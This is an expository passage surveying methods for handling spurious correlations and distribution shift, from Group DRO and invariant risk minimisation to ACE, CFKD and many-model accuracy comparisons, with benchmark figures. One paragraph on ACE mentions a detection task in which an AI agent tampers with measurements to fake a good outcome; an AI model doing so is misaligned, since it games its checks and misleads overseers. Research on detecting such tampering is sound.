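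Developers can also discard examples until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method, only about two points below Group DRO. The network needs so few images partly because it was pretrained on ImageNet. Discarding data can reduce accuracy more on other datasets, such as MultiNLI, where the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%.

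### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, which first trains a network by ordinary ERM on all the data, without group labels. It then replaces the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, with a new one fitted on a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. The method fits this new layer by logistic regression on the fixed features, with a penalty that lets it drop irrelevant ones.

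The table compares worst-group accuracies. The upweighting figures come from Sagawa and colleagues and the rest from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Data that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Upweighting | training and validation | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
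| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Validation data are the held-out examples that developers use to choose settings. Deep feature reweighting also trains on them, so it makes more use of them than the other methods do. The figure for ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 74.9% across these experiments, depending on how the researchers trained and tuned it. Differences of two or three points between the better methods are therefore weak evidence for preferring one over another.

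Kirichenko and colleagues used ERM to train a network on a version of Waterbirds where every bird was on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network could evidently recognise the birds nearly as well as the second, but it gave the background too much weight.

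Pretraining on ImageNet may have supplied many of those bird features, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch on the joined images that Shah and colleagues had used, in which a simple digit sits above a harder picture. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks again relied on it alone. But they still computed the harder feature, which a new last layer could recover with high accuracy when the lower picture was a second digit or a piece of clothing. Recovery was less accurate for cars and trucks, unless a few training images broke the correlation.

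Retraining the last layer can't restore a feature that the earlier layers have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. An ordinary ImageNet network chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

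### From causal prediction to invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO protects only against new mixtures of the groups it is given. If the groups are two hospitals where a marker on the X-ray agrees with the diagnosis 80% and 90% of the time, the marker will agree between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of them, so it remains useful for prediction. Group DRO doesn't protect against a third hospital, which might use the marker the other way round.

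In 2016, Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction, which uses environments differently. It assumes that a label's direct causes produce it in the same way when other conditions change. For each subset of the variables, the method fits a regression in every environment and checks whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all of them. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million for 20 variables. The method is even harder to apply to photographs, because it makes little sense to ask which pixels cause the label.

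Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use an example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to show what they wanted to keep from this idea. A cause X₁ has variance σ², the label is Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², and an effect of the label is X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. The best regression on X₁ and X₂ together gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so ERM relies almost entirely on X₂. Invariant causal prediction rejects even X₁, because the size of the errors changes between environments. But the best prediction from X₁ stays the same, and they chose to preserve that property.

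Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), seeks a representation of the input for which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Solving this exactly is very hard, since checking each candidate representation means solving a further optimisation problem in every environment. The practical version treats the whole network Φ as the representation and multiplies its output by a dummy classifier w, a single number fixed at 1. Training minimises

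Σ over environments e of [ loss_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of loss_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If scaling all of the network's scores up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training objective. The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a dataset they made for the purpose. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its label, but used the opposite colour for 10% of digits in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

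| Rule or network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect shape rule | 75% and 75% | 75% |
| Colour rule | 90% and 80% | 10% |
| Network trained with ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained with IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM network that saw only grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty works because colour is not equally reliable in the two training environments. For a digit in the colour that goes with label 1, the best score is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the first environment and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 in the second. A colour rule fitted to both environments together gives a score of 1.7. A larger score would lower the loss in the first environment and a smaller one would lower it in the second, so the slope of the loss is not zero in either. For shape, the best score is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 in both environments, so a shape rule that gives this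 score has zero slope in both.

The colour rule still has the lower cross-entropy loss, at 0.85 summed over the two environments against 1.12 for the shape rule. The colour rule's penalty is about 0.015 × λ, so λ must exceed roughly 20 before the shape rule has the lower total. *Fishr* (2021) lists the settings behind the published result, which were chosen by a random search over 50 trials. They include a λ of about 91,000, applied after a warm-up of 190 steps.

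### Objections to IRM

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, whose reliability changes between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with many such features. In this model, some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while d "environmental" features have averages that differ between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the learned representation is also linear, IRM needs more than d training environments to recover the invariant classifier, even with unlimited data from each environment. With d or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss uses environmental features.

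An invented example with two environments shows why. The task is to tell cows from camels. The greenness and brightness of the background are both spurious features, each with a variance of 1. In the first country, greenness averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels, and brightness averages 1 and −1. In the second, greenness averages 1 and −1, and brightness averages 2 and −2. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, so it satisfies IRM's requirement, and it is right 98% of the time. A feature for the animal's shape that averaged 1 and −1 would be right 84% of the time. In a third country, where greenness and brightness both average −1 for cows and 1 for camels, the classifier on the sum is right 8% of the time.

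Data from a suitable third country would have shown that the sum was unreliable. But photographs may well have hundreds of environmental features, while the usual benchmarks have only three to six environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' own theorem for linear models also required many environments, but they called it pessimistic because two had been enough for Colored MNIST.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments and behaves like an ERM model on all others. With 100 environmental features, these other inputs can be as rare as four in a million during training, so they barely affect the penalty. In an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input is of this kind. If the environmental correlations are strongly reversed there, the network misclassifies almost every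 input. The theorem shows that IRM's objective can't rule out such a network, but not that gradient descent would find it.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version fails even on variants of Colored MNIST, the setting where it first succeeded. The failure is clearest when colour, rather than the digit, is the invariant feature.

### DomainBed

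Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, then ran a much broader test. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a shared test-bed with seven image datasets and nine training methods. In one dataset, PACS, the environments are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each dataset, they trained on all but one environment and tested on the remaining one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

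ERM averaged 67.0%, and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of features across environments. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning explain this improvement. They do not rule out that other methods would improve with the same care.

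The table shows that their results also depended on how they chose among the 20 settings. The Colored MNIST figures average over all three choices of hidden environment, so they can't be compared with those from the IRM paper.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Group DRO, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
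| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the hidden environment, which a developer would not have. The usual method is to keep the model that is most accurate on held-out examples from the training environments. In the original two training environments, a colour rule scores 85% and a perfect shape rule 75%, so this method discards every run in which IRM worked. Leaving out one training environment doesn't help either, because IRM compares environments and only one would remain.

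Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings. This kind of choice is still difficult, and *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses 540 DomainBed runs to study which training checkpoint to keep when no target data are available.

DomainBed is weaker evidence about spurious correlations than its size suggests. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Group DRO also used only the environments as its groups in DomainBed, rather than combinations of label and background as in Waterbirds. Its poor results in DomainBed are therefore compatible with its success on Waterbirds.

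Later comparisons mostly agree that the older methods do not beat ERM. On DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports accuracies of 44.0% for ERM, 41.5% for CORAL, 33.9% for IRM and 33.3% for Group DRO. Some newer methods beat ERM. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM, but 85.5% for the method from *Fishr*, which matches the variance of gradients across environments, and 86.4% for SAGM.

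*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) contains the newest comparison. Its new causal method led on three DomainBed datasets, by roughly two to four points on average, when the researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only what sat on top of it. When they trained the whole network, with the photographs in PACS hidden, the new method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. This second test covered only one hidden environment and three runs, and the high scores left little room for improvement, but it suggests that some reported gains depend on restricting what ERM can learn.

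Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the failures of domain generalisation to the small number of training environments. The theory behind the specialised methods assumes many diverse environments. With only a few, a penalty for invariance can lead a network to discard information about core features that it would need in new environments. They report that combining several networks, or averaging one network's weights over the course of training, improves on ERM by a large margin, and neither technique needs environment labels.

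### Recalibrating unstable features

Even when IRM succeeds on Colored MNIST, it leaves useful information about colour unused. Colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time in the test environment, so a model that reversed its colour rule there would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that used shape. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how a model can do this with unlabelled inputs from the new environment.

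They start from a classifier that uses only a stable feature, here shape, and take its answers on the new inputs as provisional labels. A second classifier learns to predict those labels from the unstable feature, colour. Because the provisional labels contain errors, its predictions need a correction:

true rate of label 1 = (rate of provisional label 1 + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

Here a₀ and a₁ are the provisional labels' accuracies on examples whose true label is 0 and 1. In the test environment, only 10% of the digits in the colour that went with label 1 in training have label 1. A shape rule that is right 75% of the time predicts 1 for 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of the digits in that colour. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, the true rate. The full method uses the shape classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers, then combines the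 evidence from shape and colour.

The correction is exact if the stable and unstable features are independent among examples with the same label, so that the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to colour. With enough unlabelled inputs, the correction works even if the shape rule is barely better than chance. On Colored MNIST, the method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for IRM, 27.9% for ERM and 89.9% for a network trained on labelled test data. It also did well on one synthetic dataset that violates the independence condition, though Eastwood and colleagues could not fully explain why.

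The stable classifier is the harder requirement to meet. Its probabilities must also be accurate, because the method estimates a₀ and a₁ from them. Eastwood and colleagues trained it with IRM's penalty, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' objections apply here too. On PACS, the method's gains over ERM ranged from about one point on art to six on sketches. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, every method performed about equally well after proper tuning.

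## Training methods that are not told the spurious feature

Developers often have neither group labels nor environment labels, sometimes because nobody has noticed the shortcut yet. A training method then has to rely on a general assumption about how shortcuts differ from the rules developers want the model to learn. If the assumption is wrong for a dataset, the method may do nothing or make the model worse.

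### Training again on the mistakes

If a network learns the shortcut first, its early mistakes should fall mostly on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved something like this for their XOR task, where the network at one stage gets nearly every minority example wrong. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on the same idea. It trains a network by ERM for a limited number of passes through the data and lists the training examples the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on all the data, repeating each listed example a fixed number of times.

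The reported rates for Waterbirds imply a list of about 257 images. The table shows which groups these images come from and what the training set would look like if each of them appeared 100 times (an illustrative number).

| Group | Training images | First network's mistakes | Images after repeating the mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 |
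| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 |

The repetition lowers the share of waterbirds from 85% to 68% among images with a water background and raises it from 2% to 56% among those with a land background, so the background now predicts the label poorly.

More than half of the images on the list are waterbirds on water, which the background rule classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues suspect that they are listed because waterbirds are rare overall, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed image with another from the same group made almost no difference, so the mix of groups matters rather than the particular images.

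The 86.7% is higher than ERM's 72.6% but lower than the 91.4% that Group DRO reached with group labels. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, the gain over ERM was smaller, from 67.9% to 72.6%. The first network misclassified about 30% of the training set there. Only 2.2% of those examples came from the worst group, and most were presumably just difficult sentences.

The method also depends on stopping the first network at the right time. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well. A network trained for too long may fit every training image, leaving no errors to list. Liu and colleagues used validation images with group labels to choose the stopping point and the number of repetitions, so the method still needs some group labels, though not for the training images. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

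The method needs few labels. With 119 validation images from Waterbirds it still reached 86.9%, although half that number gave only 76.0%. The larger limitation is that someone must already suspect the background. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, reran the method without group labels. It reached 71.2% on Waterbirds, barely above their 69.1% for ERM, and 48.3% on CelebA, below their 57.6% for ERM.

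### Correcting the network along a few directions

Gourabathina and colleagues' own method also uses the first network's mistakes, but it keeps that network and adjusts only how its last layer uses the features. They train the network on 80% of the training set and run it on the remaining 20%. They then weight each held-out example in proportion to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label and γ is a constant. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99.

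The next step is to find the k directions in the network's feature space along which the weighted examples vary most. Training then learns a correction confined to those directions:

new scores = old scores + AᵀVᵀz

Here z is the list of features for an input, V contains the k directions, and training changes only A. With two labels and k = 10, A contains 20 numbers.

The restriction seems to improve worst-group accuracy, which was 90.1% on Waterbirds with the restricted correction and 82.0% when the whole last layer was adjusted. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the figures were 75.3% and 56.4%. The method assumes that the network's failures lie along a few directions. In a synthetic test where each small group needed its own direction, the worst group recovered only once k reached the number of small groups.

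Without group labels, the method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Some of the margins were small. On a registry of heart patients, it scored 94.2% and ERM scored 93.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings by the network's accuracy on its worst class. On Waterbirds, this helps detect reliance on the background, because Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set as well as the test set. A network that relies on the background therefore has noticeably low accuracy on waterbirds as a class. A developer whose validation images came from the same source as the training images would not see this low accuracy.

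The method is limited by its starting network. A low p may result from a wrong label rather than from a group that the network has learned poorly. Like deep feature reweighting, the method also can't recover a core feature that the earlier layers have discarded.

### Modelling how the input arises

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns the reverse, the probability of the input given each label, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose the label y with the highest value of

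p(input | y) × p(y)

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers remove one cause of shortcuts. As in the XOR task, an ordinary classifier that has learned the background has little error left to learn the bird from. A generative model that predicts the background perfectly still has all its error on the bird, so it has to learn both.

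A classifier that uses both shape and background need not rely on them equally. In an invented example, the two classes are equally common, a bird's shape matches its label 99% of the time, the background matches 95% of the time, and the two are independent within each class. For a bird with a waterbird's shape on land, the log-odds of "waterbird" are ln 99 − ln 19 = 4.6 − 2.9 = 1.7, a probability of 84%. If shape matches the label only 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the probability is 32%, so the classifier follows the background.

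Instead of using group labels, this approach therefore assumes that the core feature goes with the label more consistently than the spurious one. Li and colleagues tested this in simulations with a simple linear generative method. It put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the core feature's standard deviation four times as large, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary test data and the worst group.

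The classifiers for photographs were diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to an image. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it, has the model predict that noise given each label in turn, and picks the label with the smallest prediction error. The classifier for text was a language model that receives the label before the text, and the program picks the label that makes the text most probable.

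The table compares accuracies. "Shifted" accuracy is measured on the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments (online comments), on data from a new hospital for Camelyon17, and on the worst region in a later period for FMoW (satellite images).

| Dataset | ERM, shifted | Just Train Twice, shifted | Generative, shifted | ERM, ordinary | Generative, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
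| CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 65.8% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

Li and colleagues chose all settings without group labels, which is a harder and more realistic test than most. They also trained every network from scratch, which probably explains much of ERM's low score on Waterbirds. The results don't show whether the generative approach would still do better when compared with pretrained networks, which have reached about 90% accuracy on the worst group in other researchers' work.

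The image comparison is also weakened by model size, since the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network had 26 million. However, larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. The text comparison is cleaner because the two language models had the same design. The model that predicted the label from the comment reached a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, and the one that predicted the comment from the label reached 61.4%. Training the first model to predict the comment as well did not help, so the second model's advantage doesn't come simply from learning more about the text.

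The gain on CivilComments came with a drop of more than ten points in ordinary accuracy. Generative classifiers are also slow, because the model must run at least once for every possible label, and diffusion models must run many times per label. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### Predictors that disagree

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, a first network has no exceptions to get wrong. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address this case by training two predictors at once. Both must fit the labelled data but disagree on some unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, where bird and background no longer always match.

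Suppose the first predictor gives an unlabelled photograph a 0.3 probability of being a waterbird, and the second gives it 0.6. The probability that the first predicts "landbird" and the second "waterbird" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If both give 0.95, that probability is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. In each batch, ACE selects the photographs with the highest probability of disagreement in each direction and trains the predictors to disagree more confidently on only those.

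The developer has to supply a minimum rate at which the two features disagree in the new data. If that minimum is 10%, split evenly between the two directions of disagreement, ACE selects three photographs for each direction from a batch of 64.

Two earlier methods assume a fixed rate of disagreement between the features. DivDis pushes the two sets of answers towards statistical independence, which is right if the features are unrelated in the new data. D-BAT pushes for disagreement on every input, which is right only if the features never match in the new data. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules attains the lowest possible ACE loss exactly when the assumed minimum is no higher than the true rate in either direction. Training may still end at a different pair, because the proof doesn't rule out other pairs with an equally low loss.

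The developer chooses between the finished predictors by labelling a few of the new inputs on which they disagree. If one predictor has learned the bird and the other the background, a single labelled photograph of a waterbird on land is enough to tell them apart. Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match predictors to features, so the accuracies they report show how good the better predictor was, but not how reliably a developer with a handful of labels would find it.

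They tested the methods on six datasets in which the two features always matched in training, and varied how often the features disagreed afterwards. ACE with an assumed minimum disagreement rate of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%. With an assumed minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% or more but poorly at lower ones. On the usual version of Waterbirds, where the features sometimes disagree in training, ACE with the 50% minimum had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis, 33.1% for D-BAT and 51.1% for ERM.

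A developer can estimate the rate by raising the assumed minimum until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. Daniels and colleagues admit that they looked at the true rates when deciding how much worse counts as noticeable. They also name a second limitation, which seems harder to fix. The predictors can satisfy the objective by disagreeing about something irrelevant, and then neither may be the one the developer wants.

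### When the small groups have eight examples

Developers of these methods usually test them on datasets with at least dozens of exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used nine versions of five image datasets to get closer to conditions in medicine. Eight of the versions had 800 training images, with only eight in each of the smallest groups, and 200 validation images, with only two in each of those groups.

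They compared five ways to repair a network that had already learned the shortcut. Two were deep feature reweighting and Group DRO. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, also need group labels. Both look for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for sensitivity to it.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a teacher instead of group labels. An image generator alters each picture until the network changes its prediction, and the teacher judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if a face still isn't smiling and only its watermark has become bolder, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. This can add pictures to a group that had almost none.

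The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, for four of the nine versions. The group-based methods received correct group labels.

| Task and spurious feature | Before repair | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
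| Ovarian follicle stage; follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Tumour; hospital's colouring | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

CFKD was the best method in six of the nine versions. This result is less convincing because CFKD's teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and no other method had access to anything comparable. Bender also helped devise CFKD. In the tumour task shown here, where only the tumour images came mostly from one hospital, CFKD lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. The altered images looked plausible, and the researchers could not explain the drop.

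Deep feature reweighting did far worse than its 92.9% on Waterbirds would suggest. To keep the comparison equal, Delzer and Bender did not let it use the held-out images it normally learns from. In most versions it had only 32 balanced images, and the network had already trained on all of them and classified most of them correctly, so there was little error left to correct.

They also tried to obtain the group labels automatically with a tool called SpRAy, which maps the areas of each image that influenced the network's answer and then groups similar maps. The labels were nearly perfect for a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, but unusable for four of the nine versions. In the watermark task, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one of the small groups belonged there. Sometimes it sorted the images by something else, such as a black bar across some tissue samples or the colour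 behind a celebrity's head. These may well have been real spurious features that nobody had planned, so the tool was not necessarily wrong.

Choosing settings was the most general problem. With two validation images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time will get both images right one time in four, so a search over many settings is likely to find some that score 100% by luck. In one case, the search for P-ClArC's settings picked the first layer for the repair, although the sixth gave the best test results. Delzer and Bender did not test Just Train Twice, but it would presumably have the same problem because it depends on validation groups.

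### Telling the intended rule from the shortcut

When bird and background always match in the labelled photographs, adding unlabelled photographs doesn't show which of the two the developer wants to classify. ACE would produce the same two predictors for a developer who wants to classify birds as for one who wants to classify backgrounds, and each developer would have to choose between the predictors.

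Exceptions in the training data help only if their labels are correct. Daniels and colleagues note that when a correlation is incomplete, the exceptions look like labelling errors to someone who wants to predict the other feature. The labels in Waterbirds are all correct as bird labels, but 5% of them are wrong as background labels. Just Train Twice helps a developer who wants to classify birds, but for one who wants to classify backgrounds, it would repeat many of the wrongly labelled examples 100 times.

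Knowledge of the subject can supply the missing information instead of extra labels. In one of Daniels and colleagues' experiments, a model had to judge whether an AI agent had achieved a good outcome or had tampered with the measurements that reported one. Tampering happened only when the outcome was bad, so the intended predictor should answer "no" wherever the two predictors disagreed. This identified the intended predictor without any labels from the new data. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method on one of the two datasets and did worse than it on the other.

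## Comparisons of many models on real distribution shifts

Researchers developed most of these training methods on datasets whose shortcuts they already knew. To find out how much shortcuts matter when nobody has arranged the shift, other researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on one dataset. They measure each model's accuracy on new examples from the training distribution (ordinary accuracy) and on examples from a different distribution (shifted accuracy), then plot shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, with one point per model. The points would slope downwards if models with higher ordinary accuracy owed their advantage to a correlation that the shift reverses.

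### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) makes such charts from more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. On most of the shifts tested, the points lie close to an upward-sloping straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
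|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

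The lines are this straight only after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. They lie below the diagonal, so the models lose a predictable amount of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data only moved it along the line.

Miller and colleagues give a simple theory of why this might happen. Suppose the two labels are equally common and each produces a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

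probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, classifiers with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 95% have shifted accuracies of about 72% and 88%. The random movement hardly matters because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the classifier's weights.

This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of what the classifier learned. If an adversary who has seen the models picks the direction, the relation can be far from linear. A shift that reverses a shortcut is more like an adversarial shift than a random one, because it affects a feature the models learned to use.

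Under some real shifts, models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the new data don't follow a line. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. With random noise added to the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the slope negative.

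### Whether an upward line means that shortcuts are rare

The upward lines in Miller and colleagues' charts don't show that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. Miller and colleagues don't claim that they do, but researchers often take the lines as evidence of this, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Models can form an upward line even when they all rely on a spurious correlation. For example, the two Waterbirds networks trained by Sagawa and colleagues both relied on the background, but the one with the higher average accuracy also had the higher worst-group accuracy, so a line through the two points slopes upwards.

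The slope would be negative only if models with higher ordinary accuracy lost so much more accuracy under the shift that they ended up below the other models. If every model relies on the same shortcut to a similar degree, they all lose a similar amount of accuracy, so the line is lower but still slopes upwards.

An average over all the shifted examples can also hide a reversal in some of them. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for such examples with a method they call OODSelect. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. Each example then receives an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent changes the weights to minimise

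correlation(ordinary accuracy, weighted shifted accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

Here S is the number of examples the researchers want to select, and the constant λ keeps the total close to S. They chose the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation on other models. The table lists the largest subsets they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

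| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
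| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted examples and −0.60 over the selected 55,000.

The results on separate test models largely rule out the possibility that OODSelect found examples that reverse the trend by luck, simply because it searched so many. A subset that merely fit the quirks of one set of models should not produce a negative correlation in another. For the X-rays, the result also held, though more weakly, when the two sets of models shared no architecture family. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not simply picking the hardest ones.

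OODSelect looks for the sign and consistency of a trend, not its size, so even a large subset may show only a small decline. The chest X-ray subset is 3.3 times as large as the remainder, so shifted accuracy can rise overall only if the gain per example in the remainder is more than 3.3 times the loss per example in the subset (ignoring the probit transform). The 77% figure is also not the share of patients harmed by a shortcut, because a subset can include many examples that show no reversal individually, as long as others outweigh them.

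Wrong labels could produce the same pattern even if the models learned no shortcut. In a task with two labels, a model that predicts the true label 90% of the time matches only 10% of the wrong labels, while one that predicts it 70% of the time matches 30%. The better model therefore scores lower on mislabelled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the near-zero correlation among the most misclassified examples counts against this explanation. It is some evidence, but those examples probably include many that are too hard for every model, which would dilute the effect of wrong labels.

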